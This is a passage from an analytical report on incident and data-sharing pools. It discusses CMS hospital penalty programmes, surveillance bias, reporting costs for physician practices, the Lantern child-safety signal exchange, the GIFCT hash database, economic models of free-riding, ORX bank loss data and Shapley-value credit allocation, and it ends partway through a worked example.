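The six hospitals that failed the data check lost 0.6% of their Medicare payments. CMS also excluded them from its separate bonus-and-penalty scheme for the following year. The Inspector General noted that a hospital could avoid a penalty under that scheme by failing the check. In 2017 the scheme could cut payments by up to 2%, so a hospital expecting a large cut might have lost less money by having unreliable data.

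Hospitals can report infections differently without gaming the figures. When a patient with a central line has several illnesses, one hospital may attribute an infection to the line and another to something else. CDC and CMS offer training on the definitions, and hospitals under review can ask for an explanation of any mismatches. The number that did so rose from 35 in fiscal year 2016 to 146 in 2017. Hospitals that make honest mistakes need this kind of help, because they would not learn from a penalty alone what they had misunderstood.

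### Hospitals that look harder

Surveillance bias can distort comparisons even when every hospital reports honestly. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) tested for it in venous thromboembolism, in which a blood clot forms in a vein and may travel to the lungs. Some clots cause no obvious symptoms, so a hospital that orders more scans will find more clots.

They used Medicare bills for 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals in 2009 and 2010. They then divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they ordered scans for clots:

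| | Fewest scans | Most scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots per 1,000 patients, adjusted for risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Hospitals in the group with the most scans recorded 2.7 times as many clots as those in the group with the fewest. They recorded about 8 clots per 100 scans, compared with about 16 per 100 in the group with the fewest scans. This suggests that many of the extra scans were for less obvious cases, because the ratio should have stayed about the same if the extra patients scanned had equally clear symptoms. It is still possible that patients at the hospitals with the most scans had more clots, and that doctors ordered more scans because they saw more symptoms.

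Other results also suggest that the clot rate is a poor guide to quality. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often than hospitals with fewer (95.5% against 93.3%), yet they recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8). Across all hospitals, those that used preventive treatment better had slightly worse clot rates. Preventive treatment should reduce clots, so careful hospitals probably recorded more because they looked harder for them.

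Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015), in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure*, note that several studies have shown surveillance bias in the federal indicator for clots after surgery. CMS will nevertheless add a measure of clots after surgery to the data that hospitals must report, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). If that measure counts only the clots a hospital diagnoses, it will have the same bias.

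CMS could publish each hospital's scan rate beside its clot rate, so that readers could see when a high clot rate came with heavy testing. Dividing clots by scans instead would let hospitals improve their scores by ordering unnecessary scans. A fairer comparison would require hospitals to test similar patients in similar ways, but doctors would reasonably resist a rule that overrode their clinical judgment.

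### Did the penalties make hospitals safer?

In a 2020 brief, the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation argues that the measures behind the penalty are not reliable or valid enough. The brief cites a 2019 *BMJ* study in which Sankaran and colleagues examined whether hospitals became safer after CMS penalised them.

Sankaran and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to avoid mistaking recovery from an unlucky year for an effect of the penalty. This design estimates the effect at the penalty threshold by comparing hospitals just above and just below it, which have nearly the same scores. Only those above the threshold lose money, so if the penalty works, they should do better afterwards than the others.

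The study covered 3,238 hospitals and about 15.5 million Medicare patients who left hospital between July 2014 and November 2016. CMS had penalised 724 hospitals in the first year, of which 708 were in the study. The estimated effects were small:

| Outcome | Estimated change after a penalty | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 episodes of care | −0.16 | −0.53 to 0.20 |
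| Readmissions within 30 days, percentage points | −0.36 | −1.06 to 0.33 |
| Deaths within 30 days, percentage points | −0.04 | −0.59 to 0.52 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Relative to the penalised hospitals' average of 2.72 hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 episodes, the central estimate is a fall of about 6%, with an interval from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 7%. The study therefore rules out a dramatic improvement near the threshold but not a modest one.

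The comparison also cannot show whether the threat of a penalty improved all hospitals. Hospitals just below the threshold had nearly as much reason to worry about a penalty the following year as those just above it, so any improvement they shared would not appear as a difference between the two groups.

Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, compared changes in surgical infections after colon operations and abdominal hysterectomies, which count towards the programme's penalties, with changes after operations that do not. Using national data from January 2012 to September 2015, he found no significant difference. The study may have missed an effect because only about a year of the data came after the penalties began, and because hospitals that improved hygiene for all operations would have reduced infections in both groups.

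Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program is not associated with additional patient safety improvement* describes a study by Sheetz and colleagues that covered a longer period, using clinical records from a large group of Michigan hospitals for 2010 to 2018. They found no improvement beyond existing trends. Michigan may not represent the country, but clinical records are a useful check on studies that rely on hospitals' bills.

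These studies use different methods and have different weaknesses, and none found a clear benefit. Together they make it unlikely that the penalty greatly improved safety, though it may have had a small effect.

The design of the penalty helps explain its weak effect. A hospital has little reason to improve if it expects to stay well inside the worst quarter or well outside it. Because the measures are noisy, an improvement may not show up in the score. Penalties have also been highly sensitive to changes in the scoring method, which CMS has generally announced after the performance period was over, too late for hospitals to adjust their behaviour.

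### Which hospitals lose money

In the first year of the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, CMS was more likely to penalise large hospitals, teaching hospitals and those that treated more poor patients. It has since changed the scoring method. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,117 hospitals and found that the changes had not ended this pattern. Major teaching hospitals that were also safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients with low incomes or no insurance, were twice as likely to be penalised as hospitals that were neither.

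Care at some of these hospitals may be worse, so this does not prove that the scores are unfair. But teaching hospitals treat many complicated cases, and the prediction may not fully account for how ill those patients are. They may also test more often, so surveillance bias could be part of the explanation.

The CMS penalty takes money from hospitals that may need it to improve. If CMS adjusted the scores for patients' poverty, it would stop penalising hospitals for problems they cannot control, but it might hide poor care from the patients with the fewest alternatives. It could instead leave the scores unadjusted and give hospitals with bad results money and expert help, much as INPO sends staff to weak nuclear plants.

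### What reporting costs a small practice

Doctors' practices face similar demands. Medicare's Merit-based Incentive Payment System adjusts payments to about a million clinicians according to the quality and cost of their care, their use of electronic records and their efforts to improve. The programme provides unusually detailed evidence of the burden a reporting duty places on small organisations, although it doesn't pool incident reports.

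Khullar, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Time and Financial Costs for Physician Practices*, interviewed leaders of 30 practices about their 2019 costs for staff time, software and outside consultants. On average, the work cost $12,811 and took about 202 hours per physician.

| Type of practice | Average number of physicians | Cost per physician |
|---|---|---|
| Small primary care | 4.1 | $18,466 |
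| Small general surgery | 5.8 | $16,017 |
| Medium primary care | 12.0 | $13,631 |
| Medium general surgery | 19.0 | $9,690 |
| Large multispecialty | 107.0 | $4,107 |

Based on these averages, a typical small primary care practice would have paid roughly $76,000 in total, and a large multispecialty practice roughly $440,000. The large practice had about 26 times as many physicians but paid only about six times as much.

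Small practices cannot easily pass the work to cheaper staff. Physicians' time accounted for about $11,200 of the $18,466 in small primary care practices, but only about $200 of the $4,107 in large ones. Nurses and medical assistants did most of the work in large practices, while physicians in small ones each spent about 100 hours a year on tasks such as collecting data and tracking measures.

However, the sample was small. Khullar and colleagues invited 185 practices, and those that agreed to take part may have had stronger views or better records than the rest. Costs varied widely within each group, and only the difference between small surgical practices and large multispecialty ones was statistically significant. The general pattern is still plausible because much of the cost of reporting is fixed.

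The rewards did not cover these costs. Khullar and colleagues estimated that a general surgeon with a perfect score for 2018 would receive about $2,000 in 2020. The scheme has to be broadly budget-neutral, so penalties on low scorers pay for most of the rewards. Because most clinicians scored well, there was little money to share. *Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, a study of five years of the scheme, estimates that clinicians who took part throughout earned $300 to $4,000 each over the whole period. Those who served poorer patients earned less.

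A fair comparison should also include the penalties a practice avoids by taking part. Khullar and colleagues expected rewards and penalties to reach about 9% by 2022. For a surgeon with average revenue of $543,562, 21.9% of it from Medicare's fee-for-service programme, the maximum penalty would be about $10,700. This is still less than the $16,017 average cost per physician in a small surgical practice, but a practice with lower costs would have good reason to take part.

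The scheme exempts clinicians who do little Medicare business. In 2019, clinicians had to take part only if they billed Medicare for at least $90,000, saw more than 200 Medicare patients and provided at least 200 services. These thresholds are based on each clinician's Medicare business rather than the size of the practice, so a practice of four busy physicians could still have to meet the full requirements.

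Exempting small practices saves them money, but a pool that did this would get no data from them. In England, family doctors' practices and other primary care centres rarely reported incidents to the NRLS, which was one reason Howell and colleagues excluded them from their study. A pool could keep small providers involved by asking them only for serious incidents or by paying for shared reporting staff. Some of the American practices already had similar help with their reports from a local health system.

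## Technology companies: sharing signals of child sexual exploitation

Competing online services pass warnings about child sexual exploitation to one another through a programme called Lantern, whereas English hospitals sent their incident reports to a national body. Offenders often use several services, perhaps meeting a child on one, moving the conversation to another and storing images on a third, so each company sees only part of what happened. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against such abuse, launched Lantern in August 2023 after a two-year pilot. It runs the programme and asks the companies that receive warnings what they did with them.

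A Lantern record, like a cyber threat indicator, describes what someone outside the organisation that shares it did, but in Lantern that person is often an identifiable user, who may be innocent.

### From one company's finding to another's investigation

Members share "signals", pieces of information that may help another company find related abuse. They include web addresses, keywords, account details such as usernames, and hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It lets a company recognise a copy of a known image without receiving the image.

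The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case involving the streaming service Twitch and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram:

1. Twitch found suspicious activity and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States.
2. Twitch uploaded signals to Lantern. Every upload needs at least one tag from a shared list of harms, and the uploader must state how severe the violation is and whether its staff have reviewed it.
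3. Meta used the signals to investigate its own services. It found a Facebook account belonging to a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys, and an Instagram account on which he posed as a teenage girl.
4. Meta reported its additional findings to NCMEC.
5. British police later confirmed that they had arrested the man, who appeared to be a head coach at a children's football academy.

Twitch's first report might have led the police to him even without Lantern. The case still shows how a second company can add information, because Twitch could not have seen the Facebook and Instagram accounts.

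A company that receives a signal through Lantern must review it and find a violation of its own rules before removing an account or taking other action. It can then report the result back to the pool. The company that uploads a signal can limit which companies receive it. When the suspected offender is a child, the Tech Coalition works with members to restrict sharing to the company directly concerned.

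### More signals, fewer actions

The yearly figures come from the 2025 report and two earlier ones, the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and *Lantern Transparency Report 2023*. The first column of numbers includes the pilot.

| Figure | Kind of metric | To end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled at year end | Contribution (membership only) | 12 | 26 | 31 |
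| Companies that shared signals | Contribution | none given | 8 | 15 |
| Signals uploaded | Contribution | 768,044 | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Account details among those signals | Contribution | 154,748 | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Signals removed from the pool | Quality, in part | about 6,100 | 21,504 | 44,210 |
| Companies supplying enforcement data | Use | none given | 10 | 26 |
| Accounts acted against | Use | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
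| Pieces of content acted against | Use | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Web addresses removed or blocked | Use | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |

The last three rows are use metrics, although the Tech Coalition calls them outcomes. None of them shows whether fewer children came to harm, which the Tech Coalition acknowledges is inherently difficult to measure. The enforcement figures are still more informative than anything CISA published about its cyber threat feed. They exclude action that the original uploader had already taken, in an attempt to isolate what sharing added.

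Members uploaded more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, but the total number of actions they reported fell by more than two-thirds, from 244,207 to 76,928, even though 16 more companies supplied data. For every 100 signals uploaded, members reported about 82 actions in 2024 and about 8 in 2025.

This ratio is not a success rate, because a company can act on a signal from an earlier year and one signal can lead to many actions. During the pilot, for example, web addresses from the file-storage service MEGA led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. The Tech Coalition offers only general explanations for a fall this large. It says that yearly changes partly reflect how companies take in signals and track results, and that some signals concern old activity that recipients have already dealt with.

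Another possible reason is the change in the mix of signals. The number of account details uploaded fell by 87% in 2025, and their share of all uploads fell from 18% to less than 1%, while uploads of hashes and web addresses rose sharply. A username can lead an investigator to a person on another service, which is the main thing Lantern adds to older pools of known images. The number of accounts that companies acted against also fell, by 69%. The two declines may be connected, though the figures cannot prove it. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse the decline in account details and is encouraging members to upload several signals about the same offender.

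A one-off search of old signals could also have raised the 2024 figures. One new member that year checked past signals against recent high-risk activity on its service and found several users discussing the abuse of their own children. Companies that join a pool may find many matches in the backlog at first and fewer afterwards.

The summary page of the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* gives more than 350,000 enforcement actions since launch, 69% of them from 2024. Because this total is cumulative, it would have looked like progress whatever happened in 2025.

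### What the figures leave out

The reports give no error rate. The closest figure comes from a 2024 trial in which one company sent another the usernames of confirmed offenders, and the recipient took action on 73.5% of them. The remaining 26.5% were not necessarily mistakes, because an account may have been inactive or the recipient may have had different rules. Still, the share of signals that a recipient confirms would be a useful measure for the whole pool, and more useful alongside a count of the accounts that companies later restored on appeal.

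Removals are a poor substitute because the published totals combine signals that companies decide no longer qualify with those that reach their retention limit. After a removal, the Tech Coalition keeps only the signal's type and the date of removal. This protects the people concerned, but it also prevents anyone from finding out later what went wrong.

The Tech Coalition also does not publish a breakdown by member, so one company could account for nearly all the signals or actions, much as one federal partner once supplied most of the American cyber feed. Some of the figures for particular harms are broken down by type of service. Social media companies, for example, supplied 1,208 of the 1,215 signals about sextortion, in which an offender threatens to release intimate images of a child. But these breakdowns cover at most 1.3% of the signals uploaded in 2025.

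Counts for particular harms are also open to surveillance bias. Signals about AI-generated or AI-altered material rose from 327 to 5,641. Most were links to services that digitally undress people in photographs, and the count may have risen only because members started looking for such links.

Lantern's use metrics also leave out the benefit of confirming a company's earlier decisions. After Meta shared signals about a teenager in Brazil who appeared to be coercing girls, Roblox and Discord found that they had already removed some of the matching accounts. The matches made them more confident in those removals but did not add to the enforcement totals. The Tech Coalition plans to record such matches.

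### The counter-terrorism database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), another industry body, runs a pool of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. In 2022, GIFCT reported 2.1 million hashes, corresponding to about 370,000 distinct items. By 2024, the number of distinct items had risen about 10% to 408,000 (GIFCT, 2025).

In 2022, the database held almost six hashes for each distinct item. Lantern's 369,230 hashes in 2025 may include similar duplication because its members use several hashing methods, but the Tech Coalition does not report the number of distinct files.

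GIFCT's counts measure the stock of shared data, whereas Lantern's enforcement figures at least count actions taken using such data. GIFCT also counts how often it activates its emergency procedure for attacks with an online element. Activations doubled from seven in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT revised the procedure in 2025, so the increase could reflect more attacks or a greater readiness to respond.

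Accuracy has been a concern for this pool too. GIFCT (2022) covered its procedures for handling inaccuracies. A working group later reviewed what belongs in the database. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised changes during 2025 to make the database more accurate and transparent.

### Joining Lantern and staying in

Lantern is free and open to companies that do not belong to the Tech Coalition. It excludes governments, police, charities and researchers. The Tech Coalition requires every technology company that applies to have:

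- staff who can run the programme and review accounts manually;
- public privacy policies that explain when it may share information for safety;
- published rules against child sexual exploitation;
- the ability to report illegal activity to NCMEC or an equivalent body;
- an appeals process that works within a normal time for the industry;
- internal procedures for sharing and using signals;
- a commitment to follow privacy law, including a legal basis for sharing.

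Successful applicants sign a legal agreement with the other members. Each year they must train their staff in human rights and data protection, answer a survey about their legal obligations, and assess how they use and protect signals.

In 2024, 25 of the 26 members completed this review. The other had to leave because it could not meet the requirements, even after the Tech Coalition tried to help. In 2025, 30 of 31 completed it, and the remaining company had joined too late in the year to take part. These results show that the Tech Coalition enforces the rules to some extent, but the survey relies on members' own answers. The *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023), which the Tech Coalition commissioned from the non-profit consultancy BSR, recommended exploring outside audits and access for trusted researchers.

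The operator can also remove a member for breaking the legal agreement. According to BSR, the operator first notifies those concerned and works with them to correct the violation.

### Members can read without uploading

The Tech Coalition expects members to contribute regularly, which they can do by uploading signals, commenting on other companies' signals, or reporting what they did with those signals. In 2025, 23 companies met this standard, up from 12, although only 15 uploaded anything. Access does not depend on meeting the standard, and the coalition gives companies time to develop a plan.

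In a pilot that began in 2024, financial firms could read signals from a separate database but could not upload any. Block and Western Union still met the engagement standard that year. Block later used signals from Meta to close a network of 18 Cash App accounts with suspected links to the sale or purchase of abuse material.

Under a strict reciprocity rule, the pool would have excluded these firms and lost the benefit of their investigations. A company that reads signals without uploading any does little damage to this pool, because acting on a signal still serves the pool's purpose. A member that never reports results does more harm, since nobody can tell whether the data it received was useful. Yet the Tech Coalition says that reporting enforcement results is not mandatory. It planned to press companies for results throughout 2026 and to strengthen its expectations if necessary.

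Its main incentive is mild publicity. The 2024 report named the 12 companies that met the engagement standard and said that this was not meant to penalise the others. The 2025 report listed eight companies that had enrolled but were not yet contributing regularly, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom.

Small companies can use Lantern through a web interface without employing engineers, and the Tech Coalition supplies tutorials and policy templates. It also worked with Meta, which hosts the database, to shorten set-up by nearly five weeks. However, the entry requirements favour larger companies, mostly in the United States and Europe. BSR warned that smaller members might be unable to review every signal before acting or to track the metrics the Tech Coalition wants.

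Lantern cannot solve this problem simply by asking less of small members, because letting them skip their reviews could get innocent people banned. Paying for shared reviewers would be safer, though each company would still have to apply its own rules.

### False matches and due process

BSR's main concern was that a signal loses context when it moves between companies. A phrase that was harmless in its original conversation may look suspicious on its own. Grooming is also less clearly defined than images of abuse, and political pressure could lead companies to share signals about lawful discussion of sexuality or gender. BSR thought LGBTQ people and sex workers were among those at greater risk of false accusation.

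Sharing also multiplies the effect of a mistake. Suppose a company uploads an innocent person's details, and ten other members at which that person has an account review the signal. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly closing the account, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

In practice the ten companies' decisions would probably not be independent, because all ten would lack the same context. Several might then make the same mistake, and the person could lose email, social media and payment services at once. The person would have to appeal to each company separately, possibly without knowing that a shared signal had prompted the decisions. Only the original uploader can remove the signal, and removing it does not reopen accounts that other companies have closed.

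The manual review is meant to prevent this. But BSR also warned that, while most members checked signals manually, others might act on them automatically, and that laws punishing companies for missing abuse could encourage this. The Tech Coalition responded by making applicants confirm in more detail that they have enough staff to review signals and investigate cases. Like the Tech Coalition's reports, BSR's study cannot show how often false matches happen, because it describes risks around the time of the launch rather than documented cases.

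A central database may also attract government requests for information. Three members told the Tech Coalition in 2024 that they had received requests for information related to Lantern. The Coalition's policy is to reject such requests where possible and otherwise disclose the minimum the law requires. Members must tell it about any government request within 14 days, according to BSR.

These safeguards can also harm children, because a company that waits for stronger evidence may leave a child in contact with an abuser. Some false matches are therefore probably acceptable. To judge whether the balance is reasonable, outsiders need to know how many accounts companies close because of Lantern and how many they later restore. BSR points out that openness about the programme could help offenders, which is a good reason to keep the keywords secret. But publishing an annual count of successful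 appeals would do little to help anyone avoid detection.

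## Formal models of contribution, free-riding and false data

Many members of Lantern and the American cyber threat feed have received data without supplying any. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models to study why members of a pool withhold data and what rules might make them contribute. The models leave out most of what happens inside a real organisation, but they show which assumptions produce free-riding. A small change in those assumptions can reverse the result.

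### Why firms withhold even without rivalry

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that can share what they learn about computer attacks. Firm 1 spends *x*₁ on security, and firm 2 spends *x*₂ and shares a fraction *θ*₂ of what it learns. Firm 1's chance of a breach, *P*, falls as either *x*₁ or *θ*₂*x*₂ rises, with diminishing returns. If a breach would cost it *L*₁, firm 1 chooses its spending to minimise

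*P*(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂) × *L*₁ + *x*₁.

Sharing itself costs the firms nothing in this model, and a breach at one does not affect the other. They therefore have no commercial reason to withhold information.

In the simplest version, a dollar that firm 2 spends and fully shares protects firm 1 as well as a dollar of its own. Suppose two identical firms would each spend $100,000 if they worked alone. If each shares half of what it learns, each spends

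(100,000 − 0.5 × 100,000) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = $66,667.

Each also receives the equivalent of $33,333 from the other, so both are exactly as safe as before for a third less money. If firm 1 then stops sharing, it does better still:

| | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Both share half | $66,667 | $66,667 |
| Only firm 2 shares half | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Neither shares | $100,000 | $100,000 |

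Both firms have the same level of protection in every row. When firm 1 withholds, firm 2 no longer gets any help, so it spends more and has more to pass on, which saves firm 1 $16,667. Firm 2 has the same reason to withhold. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without further incentives the only stable outcome is for neither firm to share.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because if firm 2 shares nothing, firm 1 loses nothing by sharing. One-sided sharing is therefore stable too, so a small reward might be enough to attract a pool's first contributor, although the second would still lose by joining.

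Sharing can also make the members less secure. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm facing a loss of 100 cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises by about 4%, from 0.185% to 0.194%. Its total expected cost still falls by about 7%. The model includes only the members' own costs. If passengers or patients bear much of the harm, members could save money through a pool while the public became less safe.

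The paper's remedy is to make each member pay for the others' losses. Suppose that, with full sharing and the best level of spending, firm 2 would have a 10% chance each year of a $1 million breach. The pool operator pays firm 1 a fixed $100,000 a year and charges it $1 million whenever firm 2 suffers a breach, so firm 1 breaks even on average. If firm 1 withholds information and firm 2's risk rises to 15%, firm 1 loses an average of $50,000 a year.

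This scheme requires the operator to verify every loss and to know how each member's risk depends on spending and sharing, which no real operator knows with any precision. A mutual insurer such as the nuclear operators' NEIL gives its members a weaker version of the same incentive, because they pay for one another's accidents.

### How competition can increase or reduce sharing

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) added customers and prices. In its model, two firms that sell similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices.

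A firm that shares more runs a greater risk that news of its breaches will leak and drive customers away. But sharing also gives its rival's customers more confidence, which raises demand for the rival's product. The rival can then charge more, which lets the first firm raise its price too. The firm gains from sharing more until the cost of leaks outweighs the benefit of weaker price competition.

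The equations are easier to follow in a simplified case. Let *s* be the fraction of its information that a firm shares, and suppose that leaks reduce demand for its product by *ks*². Let *D* be the extra demand that full sharing would bring its rival, and let *r*, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the two products compete. For a fixed investment in security, the firm chooses

*s* = *rD* / 4*k*.

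If *D* equals *k*, a firm shares 10% of its information when *r* is 0.4 and 20% when *r* is 0.8. Closer rivals share more because they gain more from softer price competition. In the same example, the best level for society is above 50%.

Larger firms share more, since they spread the benefit over more sales. If an industry body sets the level of sharing to maximise its members' combined profits, firms share more than they would separately but less than would be best for society, because the body ignores the benefit to customers. Gal-Or and Ghose warn that firms must not use such a body to agree on prices, because that would leave customers worse off.

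The result depends on *D* being positive. If one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product, neither shares anything. Sharing also becomes less attractive if it reduces the rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then cut its prices.

In *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) reached the opposite conclusion, that companies share less when they compete more fiercely. They modelled two companies that pool training data for machine learning and compete by choosing how much to produce. The results differ because sharing training data lowers a rival's costs or improves its product, whereas sharing security information in the earlier model mainly makes customers more willing to buy from all companies.

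Sharing a safety report with a rival can help or harm the sender's own business. After Three Mile Island, every nuclear operator had reason to fear an accident at somebody else's plant, so a warning to a rival also protected the sender. A software company may win customers from a rival that suffers a breach, so it has less reason to warn that rival. Before relying on goodwill, the operator of a data pool could check whether members' sales have tended to rise or fall after a rival's publicised failure.

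### Deals between large and small firms

Tsoy and Konstantinov also let the two companies bargain over what fraction of their data each will share. The smaller company always shares everything. If the companies hold similar amounts, the larger one shares almost all of its data too, and it shares more when the learning task is harder. But if the larger company has far more data, the fraction it shares is at most of the order of

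(smaller company's data / larger company's data)^(*β* + 2),

where *β* is smaller for harder tasks. With *β* = 1, making the small company ten times smaller cuts this limit by a factor of 1,000.

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models firms, such as recommendation services, that compete on the quality of their predictions. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a customer who visits will buy. More data improves a firm's precision, but the firm loses customers when it gives data to a rival.

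Full sharing would maximise the firms' combined profits, but a firm with a lot of data could lose from it. The paper therefore proposes a contract that raises every firm's profit by the same percentage. The firm with the most data receives everything the others have, and each of the others receives just enough to keep the ratio of its precision to that firm's unchanged.

Suppose a firm with *N* records has a precision of *N* / (*N* + 1,000). Firm A starts with 3,000 records and firm B with 1,000:

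| | Records before | Precision before | Records after | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 0.750 | 4,000 | 0.800 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.500 | 1,143 | 0.533 |

Both firms' precision rises by 6.7%. If there are no other competitors, their market shares stay the same, so their profits rise by 6.7% too. But A gets all 1,000 of B's records, and B gets only 143 of A's 3,000.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that firms cannot gain under this contract by declaring less data than they have. They also tested the contract on data from a hotel recommendation system, where firms gained most when the prediction task was hard or when they started with similar amounts of data.

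The equal gain makes this a reasonable deal between companies selling hotel rooms. It would be a poor rule for safety records, because the small firm has seen fewer failures and would receive less than 5% of the large firm's records.

### Access in return for contributions

A pool that gives every member full access can end up with little more data than one member would have collected alone. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022), Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan studied this problem in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data. They found that a naive scheme leads to "catastrophic levels of free-riding" and wipes out the benefit of sharing.

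An alternative, accuracy shaping, gives each member a model whose accuracy depends on how much data that member contributes. This prevents free-riding without payments and is designed to get as much data as possible from each member.

A simple example shows how such a rule could work. Suppose each record costs a member $1,000 to collect, and a member with access to *N* records expects losses of $100,000 / *N*. Ten members could arrange matters in several ways:

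| Arrangement | Records each member collects | Records each can use | Total cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 10 | 10 | $20,000 |
| Pool with free access | 1 | 10 | $11,000 |
| Pool with the lowest total cost | about 3.2 | about 32 | about $6,300 |
| Pool open only to members who supply 19 | 19 | 190 | about $19,500 |

With free access, members stop once the pool holds ten records, because collecting an eleventh would cost a member more than it would save that member. They spend less but are no safer than they were alone. Under the last rule, a member that supplies fewer than 19 records can use only its own. It would then pay at least $20,000, so it prefers to meet the requirement.

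That rule produces the most data but leaves the members barely better off than if each had worked alone. If the records also protect the public, it may still be the best of the four. However, all of these calculations assume that members can collect as many records as they choose, and a safe member may not have 19 real accidents to record.

### ORX, the banks' exchange

Banks have run a data pool based on reciprocity for more than 20 years. ORX, a non-profit association founded in 2002, collects data on its members' operational losses, which arise from fraud, mistakes, failed systems, fines and similar events. *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*, a Risk.net report from before the launch, describes a planned rule that a bank could see data only for the types of business, such as retail or trading, in which it had submitted its own loss history.

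Like the rule for business aircraft operators in ASIAS, this one concerns the kind of data a member submits, not the amount. *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011), the association's rulebook at the time, required banks to report every loss of at least €20,000, however many they had.

The 2011 rules also closed off several ways of distorting the figures:

- Losses with the same root cause counted as one event, so a bank could not make one failure look like many.
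- Each bank reported its gross income as a measure of activity. If it left out its American losses, it had to leave out its American income too.
- Banks sent their full loss history every quarter and could correct old records.
- A bank that left could not take its data with it, so departures did not create gaps in the history.

ORX judged each delivery on its timeliness, format, completeness and compliance with the standards, and on how quickly the bank answered questions. The accountancy firm PwC put those questions to the banks and passed the answers back. Members also had to arrange an annual independent review, though the reviewer could work in another department of the same bank. New members could start with only the activities for which they had good data, provided they planned to add the rest.

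ORX also tried to hide which bank had suffered each loss. Banks reported the country of each loss but saw only the region in other members' data. ORX added new members' historical data only once at least four banks were submitting it together.

ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on data from 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion, or about €520,000 per event on average. Although the pool has grown large, ORX still requires new members to be able to submit loss data that meets its standards.

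Membership is expensive for a small bank. The 2026 subscription is £47,250, and a £59,500 joining fee brings the first year's cost to £106,750. But the strict rule that firms must give data to get data covers only part of what the association offers. Its ORX Lite service gives firms the full annual report without requiring them to take part in the loss exchange.

Besides reciprocity, banks had a regulatory reason to join. New international rules were about to require them to hold capital against operational losses, and banks that used an advanced measurement method could have cut that requirement by up to 25%. They needed good loss data to qualify, and even large banks' own records were incomplete. The organisers of a pool whose members have no such outside use for the data can't expect the same response to a reciprocity rule.

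In *Trust is critical for operational risk loss databases*, Kiss and Homolya use game theory to examine why some countries have no exchange for operational risk loss data, and they blame a lack of trust.

### Withholding warnings from members who contribute little

Strict reciprocity is harder to defend when the pool holds urgent warnings. Suppose an operator learns of a fault that would cause $10 million of harm to the public, and a non-contributing member has a 5% chance of having the same fault. If a warning would prevent the harm, withholding it from that member adds $500,000 of expected harm. The member may have saved only $50,000 by not writing a report, and the people who would be hurt had no say in whether it contributed.

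The threat may not work either. Members know an operator that cares about safety will be reluctant to stay silent about a real danger, and if they expect it to give in, they have no reason to contribute. An operator that did stay silent might also face difficult questions in court.

The case for reciprocity is that members who receive every warning whether or not they report may stop reporting, leaving the pool with no warnings to send. An operator can address this real risk by sending warnings to everyone but making other benefits conditional on reporting, such as benchmarks, detailed analysis, access to the full archive or a vote on what to study next. Members then have a reason to contribute, and none are denied a warning about a known danger. ORX can apply a strict reciprocity rule more safely because banks use its data mainly for benchmarking and for modelling future losses.

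### Sharing out credit with the Shapley value

An operator who wants to reward contributions must decide how much of the pool's value each member created. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a standard answer. Imagine the members joining one at a time and credit each with the value it adds on arrival. A member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival:

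*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of members, *v*(*S*) is the value of the data held by a group *S*, and the sum covers every group that does not include member *i*.

Suppose A reports failures 1, 2, 3 and 4, B reports 3, 4 and 5, and C reports 6. Each distinct failure is worth one point:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
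|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
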